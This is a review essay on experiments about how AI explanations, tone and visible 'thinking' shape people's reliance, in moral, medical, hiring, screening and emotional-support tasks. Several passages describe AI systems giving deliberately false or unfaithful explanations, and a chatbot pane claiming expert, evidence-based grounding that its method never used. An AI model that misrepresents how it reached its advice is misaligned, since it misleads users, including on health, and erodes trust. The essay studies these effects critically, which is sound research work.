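However, the conditions protected participants fairly well from the AI's errors. Everyone had read accurate descriptions of the three styles at the start and could reopen them while the AI was helping, and the whole session took only about 15 minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have no such descriptions and may hear the same false account many times. We don't know whether the damage would then be greater, but this experiment gives no reason to assume that it would stay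 small.

### Confident and friendly wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. They had GPT-4 rewrite the texts without changing their content, adding words such as "definitely" for a confident tone and "might" or "perhaps" for a hedged one.

| Tone | Reported an error (right verdict) | Reported an error (wrong verdict) | Agreement with right verdicts | Agreement with wrong verdicts |
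|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% | 4.97 | 2.46 |
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% | 5.11 | 2.52 |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% | 5.16 | 2.42 |

Fewer people reported errors when the tone was confident. The researchers describe the figures for each tone as averages over the three kinds of planted error, but the numbers are consistent only if those averages also include the texts with sound reasoning. With right verdicts, for instance, people reported errors in about 46% of flawed texts and 35% of all texts, and the figures for the three tones average 35%. Some of the drop under the confident tone could therefore be a drop in false alarms. But false alarms were too rare with right verdicts to explain all of it, and a separate breakdown shows lower detection under the confident tone for every kind of error, with the largest drop for omissions.

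The size of the effect is uncertain. If equal numbers of people read each tone, the drops of 7 and 10 points could each be due to chance, and the two together only just exceed what chance would easily produce. The confident tone did not make people agree more with the verdict or trust the system more, although Park and colleagues conclude that it inflates reliance. People noticed errors no more often with hedged wording than with neutral wording.

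Sun and colleagues found a clearer effect on acceptance when they ended some of the chatbot's reasoning with a sentence about its own certainty, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question." People accepted 96% of answers when the chatbot said it was certain, 91% when it said nothing about its certainty, and 84% when it said it was hesitant. The sentence was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. Since the answers were apparently all correct, the hesitant sentence made people reject more correct answers. The experiment could not show whether it would also make them reject wrong ones, which is the point of uncertainty wording as a remedy.

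The two results may differ partly because only the participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment could compare tones. Each of them saw certain, hesitant and plain versions one after another, so the contrast was hard to miss, while each participant in the moral experiment saw one text in one tone. An outright statement that the chatbot is unsure is also easier to notice than a few added words like "perhaps".

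Related experiments have changed the manner of a chatbot's whole reply instead of its displayed reasoning. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when its manner was warm, and that they kept relying on it even though they had fact-checking tools. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Liao and Sundar think that conversation weakens a common belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. If they are right, a chatbot could produce this effect without giving any reasons for its answers.

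### False explanations read one at a time

Comparison also affects how people judge an explanation's honesty. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI's help. The AI suggested headlines in eleven styles. Some included an explanation of the AI's choice, some gave no reasons, and two included an explanation that the researchers had told the AI to make false.

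Participants first rated their trust in each reply separately. Their ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the styles of reply. When they then ranked groups of replies by trustworthiness, they placed false explanations below ordinary ones, but above replies that gave no reasons and only said that the assistant had thought carefully.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can recognise misleading replies when they can compare them with others, but are poor at catching deception in a single reply. The second conclusion matters more for ordinary use, because a chatbot normally gives one reply at a time. However, it rests only on a lack of significant differences, and the experiment would have had trouble detecting a moderate difference because nearly all the ratings were clustered towards the top of the scale.

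It is also unclear whether participants' rankings reflected how faithful the explanations were. Readers can't tell from the text whether an explanation reflects how the model chose a headline, and they may have ranked the deliberately false explanations lower because those fit the headlines badly. The researchers assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, which they list as a limitation. Hao and colleagues' later experiments suggest that many such explanations are not. If so, some of the ordinary explanations may also have been false but sounded more plausible to participants.

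Headlines have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether false explanations lead people to accept wrong answers. It does suggest that asking users to rate a chatbot's replies one at a time is a poor way to find out whether its explanations are genuine.

### Trust after an error

Trust can fall only if people notice an error or sense that something is wrong. Costello and colleagues found that people reported more trust in AI after a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory than after one argued against it.

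When researchers plant errors in the reasoning, trust falls moderately on average. In the moral experiment, a flaw in the reasoning behind a correct verdict lowered trust on a scale from 1 to 7, with drops ranging from 0.7 points for an omission to 1.4 points for an invented detail. These averages include the many people who reported no error, so trust probably fell more among those who reported one.

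Flawed reasoning also lowers people's trust in the chatbot itself. After each question, Sun and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the answer and how much they trusted the chatbot in general. On a five-point scale, flawed reasoning lowered trust in the answer from 4.09 to 3.81 and trust in the chatbot from 3.87 to 3.64, so a single flaw reduced general trust almost as much as trust in the answer. The published averages don't show whether people also became less willing to accept the next answer, because they combine all positions in the sequence. The underlying data could show this, since each participant read three flawed and three sound pieces of reasoning in varying order.

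In the experiment on buildings, by contrast, reading twelve false explanations in a row had little effect on people's trust in AI. Their trust afterwards was 47% of the scale, compared with 49% for people who had read correct explanations and 45% for people who had seen only the advice. Either most people who read the false explanations did not notice that they were false, or they noticed but did not lose trust in the AI because its advice seemed good.

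There is much less evidence on recovery. Sun and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues each studied people in a single session, so we can't tell from their studies whether someone who catches a chatbot's mistake checks its answers days later. Corrections undid false beliefs in Costello and colleagues' experiment, but a person can give up a false claim without changing how much they trust its source.

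How people lose trust may also depend on who checks. Yazan and colleagues report that whether someone verifies a chatbot's answers depends on characteristics of the user, and that some people always check while others never do. If this holds outside the experiment, mostly people who were already careful will catch errors. The others may keep trusting the chatbot because they never find out it was wrong.

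Records of real conversations give some idea of what people do when they notice an error. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), a Radboud University thesis, studied exchanges in which users noticed a mistake, taken from WildChat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Some users contradicted the false claim directly. Others tested the chatbot with a question they already knew the answer to, which is an easy way to find out how far to trust it on other things. Such records leave out anyone who noticed the mistake and left without replying, so they can't show how often an error ends the conversation.

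## Experiments on medical, hiring and screening decisions

Most people in the experiments so far had no training for the task, lost at most a small bonus when they were wrong, and had no information about the question that the AI lacked. People who consult an AI at work often differ on all these points. A doctor has trained for years, a mistake can hurt a patient, and an interviewer has met the candidate. Any of these differences might help someone resist a misleading explanation.

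### Medical students choosing a drug

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, recruited 257 students in the clinical years of a Chinese medical school. Each student read 15 exam cases and, for each patient, divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right one. Students then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. Half of them also saw an explanation. For one patient, a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack who needed a drug to lower his blood fats, the explanation compared his test results with the recommended limits and described what the suggested drugs do.

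GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the cases in the test bank, and the students scored 61.7% on a preliminary test without it. The instructions told them that the AI was right more than 70% of the time but could be wrong. The paper calls the students physicians and their choices diagnoses. It measures accuracy as the share of points a student finally put on the right drug.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
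|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The loss fell mainly on students who had favoured the right drug before the AI contradicted them. They ended with 35.7% of their points on that drug if they saw only the advice, and 21.3% if they also saw an explanation. Students who had started with a wrong drug had almost no points on the right one to lose when the AI was also wrong. When the AI was right, explanations helped them by 13.9 points.

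Khanna and colleagues also used how far each student moved towards the AI's advice to infer how accurate the student believed the AI to be. Explanations raised this figure from 83.9% to 88.2% when the AI was right, and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. So the students could partly tell right advice from wrong, but explanations raised their trust in both by similar amounts.

The paper goes further and concludes that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, on the grounds that explanations increased the size of students' revisions more after wrong advice than after right advice. But when the AI was right, students already favoured the right drug in about 60% of cases, which left them less room to revise their answers. When the AI was wrong, explanations did raise students' confidence, from 0.84 to 0.89 on a scale from 0.2 (points spread evenly) to 1 (all points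 on one drug).

Half the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each. Khanna and colleagues report that probabilities made misleading explanations more harmful, because explanations of wrong advice lowered students' scores by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without. That difference could easily be due to chance, and students who saw explanations of wrong advice still scored higher with probabilities. They put 11.6% of their points on the right drug, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation, perhaps because the second drug listed was sometimes the right one.

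### The point at which explanations stop paying

Whether the explanations were worth having depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *p* of cases, the average effect of explanations on accuracy, in points, is:

6.3 × *p* − 4.9 × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 73%, this is 4.6 − 1.3, a net gain of 3.3 points. The effect is zero when:

*p* = 4.9 ÷ (6.3 + 4.9) = 44%

Explanations therefore raised accuracy on average as long as the AI was right more than 44% of the time. An AI below that level would do worse than the students did alone, so people would have little reason to consult it. By Khanna and colleagues' own figures, then, explanations raise average accuracy for any AI worth using on this task, although their paper presents the result as a paradox and a warning against requiring explanations everywhere.

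The 44% figure is uncertain. The students who saw explanations seem to have started slightly ahead, since the published breakdown implies that their first choices were right a few points more often. Correcting for this puts the gain at about 5.7 points and the loss at about 5.4, which moves the break-even point to 49%. The paper's more cautious statistical model puts the gain between 3.6 and 8.5 points and the loss between 0.3 and 8.6. Even the smallest gain combined with the largest loss gives a break-even point of 70%, just below GPT-4o's accuracy.

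The calculation also assumes that all wrong drugs are equally harmful. At 73% accuracy, explanations would no longer help overall if the wrong drugs students chose because of the AI were about 3.5 times as harmful as the wrong drugs they avoided because of it. We can't tell from an exam key whether they are.

The break-even point was low mainly because a wrong explanation could lower students' scores only a little. When the advice was wrong, students choosing among five drugs put only 14.3% of their points on the right one even without an explanation. The formula can't safely be applied to tasks where people would often have resisted the advice if it came without an explanation. In Si and colleagues' true-or-false task, for instance, the break-even point against Wikipedia passages was about 70%.

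### Students who knew more

Khanna and colleagues sorted the students into quarters by the accuracy of their first answers, and the most accurate quarter lost the most. The last column below shows the break-even value for each quarter, calculated with the same formula.

| Accuracy of first answers | Effect of explanations, AI right | Effect of explanations, AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
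| Lowest quarter | +5.2 points | −2.6 points | 33% |
| Second quarter | +9.0 | −4.6 | 34% |
| Third quarter | +4.2 | −5.2 | 55% |
| Highest quarter | +4.2 | −10.0 | 70% |

Explanations from an AI that was right 73% of the time therefore gave the best students little or no benefit. The paper reports a net loss of 2.0 points for this top quarter of students, but its own figures for right and wrong advice give a net gain of 0.4 points.

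Knowledge still helped. After wrong advice with an explanation, the best students put 15.5% of their points on the right drug, more than the weakest students did after wrong advice alone (9.2%). It is plausible that the best students lost more from misleading explanations, since they had more right answers to lose. But this finding is tentative, because each quarter contained only about 64 students and the differences between the quarters' losses could be due to chance.

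The same caution applies to the finding in the paper's abstract that explanations hurt competent but unsure students and help overconfident weak ones. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the performance of competent but unsure students by 12.4 points, compared with 5.9 points for competent and confident students. But this analysis was exploratory, and the statistical tests for such differences after wrong advice were not significant.

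### Doctors and lay people

Qualified doctors did better in the most recent large study. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions with an AI's help, and compared several kinds of explanation, including text from a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

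Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, among lay people, the language model's explanations produced the largest improvement when the AI was right, about 13%, and the largest decline when it was wrong, about 21%. If both figures are percentage points, the break-even accuracy is 62% for lay people, compared with 44% for medical students. The comparison is rough because the lay people's figures may include the effect of the advice as well as the explanation.

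The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. But Xu and colleagues found that both physicians and lay people did worse when they saw a wrong suggestion before making their own judgement. Expertise seems to have protected the physicians more from the explanation than from the suggestion. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu observes that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most easily misled by it.

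This seems to conflict with the result for the best medical students. One difference is that physicians have seen many patients and can compare the advice with the picture. The students chose drugs from a written case, and the explanation used the same facts they had. Confidence may also matter. Competent students who were confident lost less than those who were unsure, and physicians are probably more confident in their own judgement than students. Neither study tested these ideas directly.

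Beginners seem especially vulnerable to misleading explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) was a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Students who saw misleading explanations were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence could not help them spot their mistakes. The trial was less than half the size of Khanna and colleagues' experiment and may have missed a modest benefit from correct explanations.

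Older studies give less reason to think medical training is enough to prevent overreliance. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with an AI's help, and explanations in words led them to rely on it too much. The study separated errors in the AI's answer from errors in its explanation. Accurate explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong answers, and people also did worse when a right answer came with an explanation that contained many errors. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the answer, which is what readers need if they use the explanation to judge the answer.

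Michigan Engineering reports on an earlier experiment in which clinicians worked with deliberately biased AI models. The explanations showed when a model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians performed worse with the biased models, and the explanations did not help them recover. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) found that clinicians tended to follow wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation, but each group saw only one wrong prediction.

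These older explanations were often scores or marks on an image, so the results may not carry over to text from a chatbot. The results do show that a visible flaw in an explanation helps only if the reader recognises it as a flaw and knows what to do about it.

### A fact the AI lacked

A person who knows something relevant that the AI doesn't has a specific reason to overrule it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether people make less use of such knowledge when they see the AI's reasoning. They asked 752 people, about 61% of whom had some hiring experience, to act as hiring managers.

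Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this rating, and the researchers told participants this. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw no reasoning from the AI, another saw brief reasoning, and a third saw longer reasoning with three arguments.

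| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once people had the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Once they had the extra rating, people in every group agreed with the AI less and made much more accurate decisions. But people who saw reasoning adjusted less, and their accuracy improved less. Longer reasoning increased agreement no more than brief reasoning did.

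Chen and colleagues say that reasoning "crowds out" people's knowledge. The smaller gain doesn't prove this by itself, because it could come from lower final accuracy or higher starting accuracy. Higher starting accuracy explains part of it, since the researchers report that reasoning brought "modest accuracy gains" on the first 20 candidates, where agreeing with the AI was usually sensible.

The paper plots the accuracy for each half without stating it in the text, but the agreement rates allow an estimate. On the first 20 candidates, people who saw the longer reasoning agreed with the AI 2.0 points more often than people who saw none. Each extra agreement can correct at most one wrong decision, so if the reasoning only made people agree more often, it raised their starting accuracy by at most 2.0 points. Their accuracy then improved by 15.0 points, compared with 18.2 for people who saw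 no reasoning. On the same assumption, at least 1.2 points of that 3.2-point difference must come from lower final accuracy. For the brief reasoning, lower final accuracy accounts for at least 0.7 points of a 2.0-point difference.

Seeing the reasoning therefore probably did lead people to make worse use of the extra rating, but the effect was small. With the longer version, the loss was between 1.2 and 3.2 points, or less than one decision in 20. People who saw that version still gained more than four-fifths as much from the extra rating as the other group did.

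The reasoning in this experiment was also more one-sided than a raw trace. The researchers had a model condense Gemini's trace into three reasons for the final decision, written as if the decision had not yet been made. The brief version gave only the first line of argument. In one example, it argued against hiring a candidate rated 1 for education and 3 for experience because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and a 4 for education. It didn't mention that the company had hired another person with a 4 for education and even less experience. The ten past decisions also included two people with identical ratings, only one of whom was hired, a clue that the AI was missing something important.

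Explanations can also help people use private knowledge. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied decisions about loans. In a secondary experiment, explanations that complemented people's private information made their decisions more accurate, although people undervalued these explanations. An explanation may help if it shows what the AI has already taken into account, because people then know what to add. Chen and colleagues' participants already knew which rating the AI lacked, so they had little to learn about that from the reasoning.

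### Screening applications for a prize

The hiring task was artificial, with an outcome that followed from three numbers. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic task, screening applications to MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises. Solve's staff screen thousands of applications a year and reject about half before outside judges see them. In the study, 228 people screened 48 real applications to Solve's 2024 challenge on health equity. Of the participants, 72 were Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, whom the researchers counted as experts, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates.

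Screeners checked five criteria, such as whether the applicants had built a prototype and whether the application was worth an outside reviewer's time. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it. They had two and a half minutes per application. About 21 people judged each application in each condition, for 3,002 decisions in all.

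| GPT-4's recommendation | Screeners agreed, no AI shown | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Screeners working without AI rejected only 38% of the applications that GPT-4 rejected. Seeing GPT-4's recommendation raised that share by 22 percentage points, and adding the reasons raised it by another 5, so the recommendation itself had most of the effect. GPT-4 was much stricter than the screeners, partly because the researchers set its threshold to match Solve's aim of rejecting more than half of applications.

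The reasons mattered where screeners could not easily check them. Screeners followed GPT-4's recommendations to reject 12 points more often with reasons when the criterion was a matter of opinion, such as overall quality. For factual criteria, such as the lack of a prototype, they followed them about equally often with and without reasons. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts, so familiarity with the programme did not clearly protect screeners from this effect.

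Agreement with GPT-4 shows reliance but not whether the decisions were good. Two later versions of the paper assess decision quality but describe the result differently. In the conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both kinds of AI help led to better screening than no AI, but adding reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version, which reports that recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons.

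In both versions, giving reasons made people follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions compared with the recommendation alone. The versions differ on whether people who saw reasons still did better than people without AI. Wright reports that in the newer version, the problem came from rejections, because screeners who saw reasons were more likely to go along with GPT-4 in rejecting applications that an expert panel thought should advance.

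The small number of applications limits this finding. GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48, and the panel must have disagreed with only some of those recommendations. Many people judged each application, but a few unusual ones could still have strongly influenced the result. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, advise organisations to withhold an AI's reasons from people who screen ideas. One experiment with one prize is a narrow basis for that advice, but an organisation could easily test it on its own applications.

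Lane and colleagues also tracked screeners' mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a factual criterion, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen its reasons. They may have found errors by looking harder, or they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

MIT Solve went on to use an AI tool with its own staff. According to its *Did AI Get It Right?*, the tool sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", and only those in the last group require a staff member's decision. For the others, whether anyone checks the AI's verdict matters more than whether reasons would help or mislead a screener.

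### What was at stake, and who decided what was right

All three experiments found that reasons made people follow the AI more, but they tested different people under different conditions.

| | Khanna and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Lane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Medical students | Online participants, most with some hiring experience | Solve experts, students and recent graduates |
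| What they could gain | Pay that depended on accuracy, about $15 in all, plus donations to patients | 7.5 cents for each right decision | $15 to $20 or course credit |
| What counted as right | An exam's answer key | The researchers' formula | An expert panel's verdict |

The stakes were low in each case. To imitate a doctor's responsibility for a patient, Khanna and colleagues tied donations for people with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, to the students' accuracy, but the donations came to about a dollar per student. In the hiring experiment, even the largest plausible effect of the longer reasoning would have cost a participant about 5 cents over the last 20 candidates. Solve's screeners worked on real applications, but their pay did not depend on being right.

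None of these experiments compared higher stakes with lower ones, so they can't show whether people resist misleading explanations better when more depends on the decision. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment suggests they might, since a larger bonus reduced over-reliance. But in Chan's loan experiment, people whose own bonuses depended on repayment sought out the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, and people who saw this were more likely to overrule it.

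How each experiment defined a right answer also affects what its result means. The exam key and the hiring formula gave definite answers, so the researchers could count errors exactly. But a real patient may have more than one suitable treatment, and no formula settles who will do a job well. The panel's verdict is less certain, but closer to how organisations judge ideas. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post about the study by the company Okoone. If the panel and GPT-4 both rejected an unconventional application, the experiment counted rejecting it as correct, even if the project would have succeeded.

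## Experiments on a chatbot's visible thinking when people seek personal help

The stressed participant with too many tasks was one of 234 Americans in Cox and colleagues' experiment. Each wrote to the chatbot twice, once about a habit they wanted to improve and once about a recent situation that had left them with a difficult feeling. They chose their own topics, which included sleep, smoking, stress at work and quarrels. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, answered each message with a suggestion of one or two sentences, and the exchange ended there.

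Before the suggestion appeared, 77 people saw five seconds of emotionally supportive thinking, and 80 saw thinking that emphasised expertise. The other 77 saw no thinking. Everyone then rated the chatbot.

| | Emotional thinking | Expertise thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
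| Overall perceived empathy (0 to 100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Respect (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Wish to talk to it again (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Compared with no thinking, emotional thinking significantly raised ratings of emotional responsiveness, empathy and warmth. Expertise thinking significantly raised only ratings of understanding and trust. Competence, respect and the wish to talk to the chatbot again did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the wish to talk again rose by 0.6 points with emotional thinking, nearly as much as warmth did (0.7), so the experiment may have been too small to confirm a real effect.

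The increases in empathy and in understanding and trust were each about 10 points, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range of about 2 to 18 points for each. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0033 for the overall empathy test, but the test statistic printed next to it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

### What the ratings measured

The experiment's design almost guaranteed some of the rise in empathy ratings, because people read that the chatbot aimed to validate their feelings and then rated statements such as "The chatbot sympathized with me."

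Only one of the four items in the score for understanding and trust is about whether the person trusted the chatbot. The other three are about whether it understood their goals, needs and intentions. If the items count equally, a 13-point rise on those three would produce the whole difference without any change in trust.

People who saw the thinking pane also had to wait, and the group without it did not. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested the effect of waiting by itself. They had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds, but they did not trust the information significantly more. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign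 that the AI was thinking or processing.

Waiting may therefore explain part of the impression that Cox and colleagues' chatbot was making an effort. One participant liked that it "took time to answer me mindfully". The wait can't explain why emotional thinking scored 10 points higher than expertise thinking on emotional responsiveness, because both groups waited equally long. The two kinds of thinking did not differ significantly on understanding or trust, however, so the experiment doesn't establish that mentioning expertise raised either score.

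### People who disliked the display

Some participants found the emotional thinking "patronizing", "weird" or "inauthentic". One wrote that the chatbot tried to sympathise but "it felt fake", another was "irritated because it took too long", and a third wanted direct answers and "not a pop psych opinion". Cox and colleagues don't report how many people felt this way. Average ratings still rose, so a company that looked only at averages would not notice that the display put some users off.

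Both kinds of thinking also raised people's expectations, which left them disappointed with the chatbot's advice. One person who had read the emotional thinking expected more empathetic and personal advice than the chatbot gave. Another, who had read the expertise thinking, expected a strategy and got a basic suggestion.

Several people called the expertise version cold or uncaring, especially when they had written about their feelings. But the ratings don't show that it seemed colder than a chatbot without visible thinking. For problems about feelings, it scored 43.7 for emotional responsiveness, compared with 39.6 for the chatbot without visible thinking. People may have been reacting to the short, practical advice, which every group got.

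### Claims about where the advice came from

Cox and colleagues prompted GPT-4o separately for the thinking and the advice. For the expertise thinking, they told it to state the chatbot's values and intentions and to highlight that its responses would be "grounded in reliable knowledge and expert guidance". For the advice, they gave it the person's message and asked for a solution in one or two sentences. The advice prompt did not include the thinking text or mention evidence or experts.

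One participant felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents. The pane described guidance based on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The chatbot then suggested setting aside time each week for calls or visits. The advice is sensible, and psychologists might well agree with it, but the published method included no step for looking up studies.

Some readers treated the chatbot's displayed thoughts as information about the advice. One wrote, "It affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources." Others said the professional tone made them more willing to follow the suggestion. The display could therefore raise people's confidence in the advice even if it misdescribed how the chatbot produced it.

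Unfaithful reasoning in the hint tests left out an influence on the answer, whereas the text here claimed an influence that the method didn't provide for. A reader can't easily check such a claim, because it names no study or expert.

The claim matters more when a person may need professional help. Another participant wrote that they barely ate most days because they only ate when they thought of it. The pane described well-researched information and guidance from nutrition experts, and the chatbot suggested regular small meals with alarms as reminders. A doctor would probably ask about weight loss and eating disorders first. Someone who believed experts had already shaped the advice might see less reason to consult one, although the experiment did not test this.

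Cox and colleagues deliberately separated the two prompts so that the groups would differ in what they saw but not in the quality of the advice. In a commercial reasoning model, the reasoning can influence the answer, so a stated aim of using good evidence might improve the advice. The model would still have to consult some evidence to meet that aim.

### Short inner reflections in a mental health chatbot

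Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025), in *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, tested a display more closely connected to the reply. In their study, 188 people talked to a support chatbot about a difficult situation with another person, typically for about nine minutes. For each message, GPT-4o-mini wrote an "inner thought" of at most six words, such as "Feeling betrayed can be isolating", and then a reply of two or three sentences. Half the participants saw these thoughts in a separate field just before the reply, and the software hid them from the other half.

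This design avoids two problems in Cox and colleagues' experiment. In both groups, the model wrote the thought and the reply in a single output, so the thought could influence the reply in the same way. The display also added only about one second of waiting.

People who saw the chatbot's thoughts gave it a median empathy score of 74.0 out of 100, compared with 64.5 from people who did not. The median score for understanding and trust was 73.8 with the thoughts and 67.1 without them. The gain in empathy was about as large as the one from Cox and colleagues' emotional thinking, which was measured with the same questionnaire. Schmidmaier and colleagues' chatbot already validated people's feelings in its replies, and even without the display it scored far higher than Cox and colleagues' chatbot. Visible thinking therefore seems to help even when the reply itself is warm.

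Schmidmaier and colleagues describe their effects as small. They did not correct for testing several outcomes, but argue that consistent results on three empathy measures make a false positive less likely. This argument is weakened by the overlap between the measures, since the overall score is made up of the other two. Cox and colleagues provide stronger support for the result because they found something similar with different people.

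The higher ratings came with no clear change in how people used the chatbot. People sent a median of 11 messages with the display and 10 without it, and the median message length was 14 words in both groups.

A six-word reflection can mislead people about whether the model has feelings, just as the expertise thinking could mislead them about sources. The prompt told the model to write in the first person, with openings such as "I feel", and gave "That makes me sad" as an example, so the resulting text is not evidence that the model felt anything. Schmidmaier and colleagues warn that such displays may lead people to overestimate a system's emotional intelligence, and they recommend wording that avoids claims of actual emotions. Their own prompt did not follow this recommendation, and they did not ask participants whether they thought the reflections were genuine.

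The researchers excluded people with an uncontrolled mental health condition that significantly affected their daily lives. Many of the remaining participants had some experience of anxiety (120 people) or depression (82), and they rated the chatbot's empathy about the same as others did. The researchers found no sign that the display's effect depended on gender, use of mental health apps or how emotional the topic was, but they do not report testing whether it depended on experience of anxiety or depression.

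### Wrong recommendations for treating depression

Neither of these experiments gave people advice that the researchers knew was wrong. An earlier one did, but its participants were clinicians. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians, nearly all psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best choice (1). A simulated AI recommended a good drug in eight cases and a poor one in four. In another five cases, the clinicians had no recommendation, and their choices scored 0.357 on average.

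| Explanation shown with the recommendation | Score when the AI was right | Score when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Statement that it was based on the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored significantly lower with a wrong recommendation explained by facts from the patient's history (0.262) than with no recommendation (0.357). A wrong recommendation without an explanation already lowered the score to 0.298, which accounts for most of the loss. The further drop to 0.262 could easily be due to chance, so the experiment shows that wrong recommendations can harm prescribing, but not that explanations add to the harm.

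Clinicians scored highest with the rules of thumb when the AI was wrong. Fok and Weld's account would predict this, because a clinician can check a rule against the patient's symptoms, but the difference could also be due to chance. The statement about diagnosis codes, an empty explanation like those in the diet app experiment, did not make clinicians more likely to make mistakes.

These clinicians were willing to overrule the AI. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, and those who knew it extremely well chose it 5% of the time. The clinicians as a group had prescribed antidepressants for a median of ten years. A person who asks a chatbot about their own distress has no comparable experience to help them judge its advice, so the results are weak evidence of how well that person would resist a bad suggestion.

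### Whether people act on personal advice

Higher ratings matter partly because many people say they follow chatbots' advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice. For the most serious problems, the figure was 62%. In the hobby group, 60% also reported following advice, so some of these reports may concern minor tips or reflect a readiness to say yes. The personal advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with a chat about hobbies.

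That experiment did not vary displayed reasoning, so it can't show whether visible thinking makes people more likely to act. Cox and colleagues asked people to describe their willingness to follow the suggestion but did not measure it. Participants' comments suggest that seeing the thinking made them more willing. However, the researchers asked only the people who had seen thinking what effect it had on their feelings, and asking that way can prompt people to report an effect.

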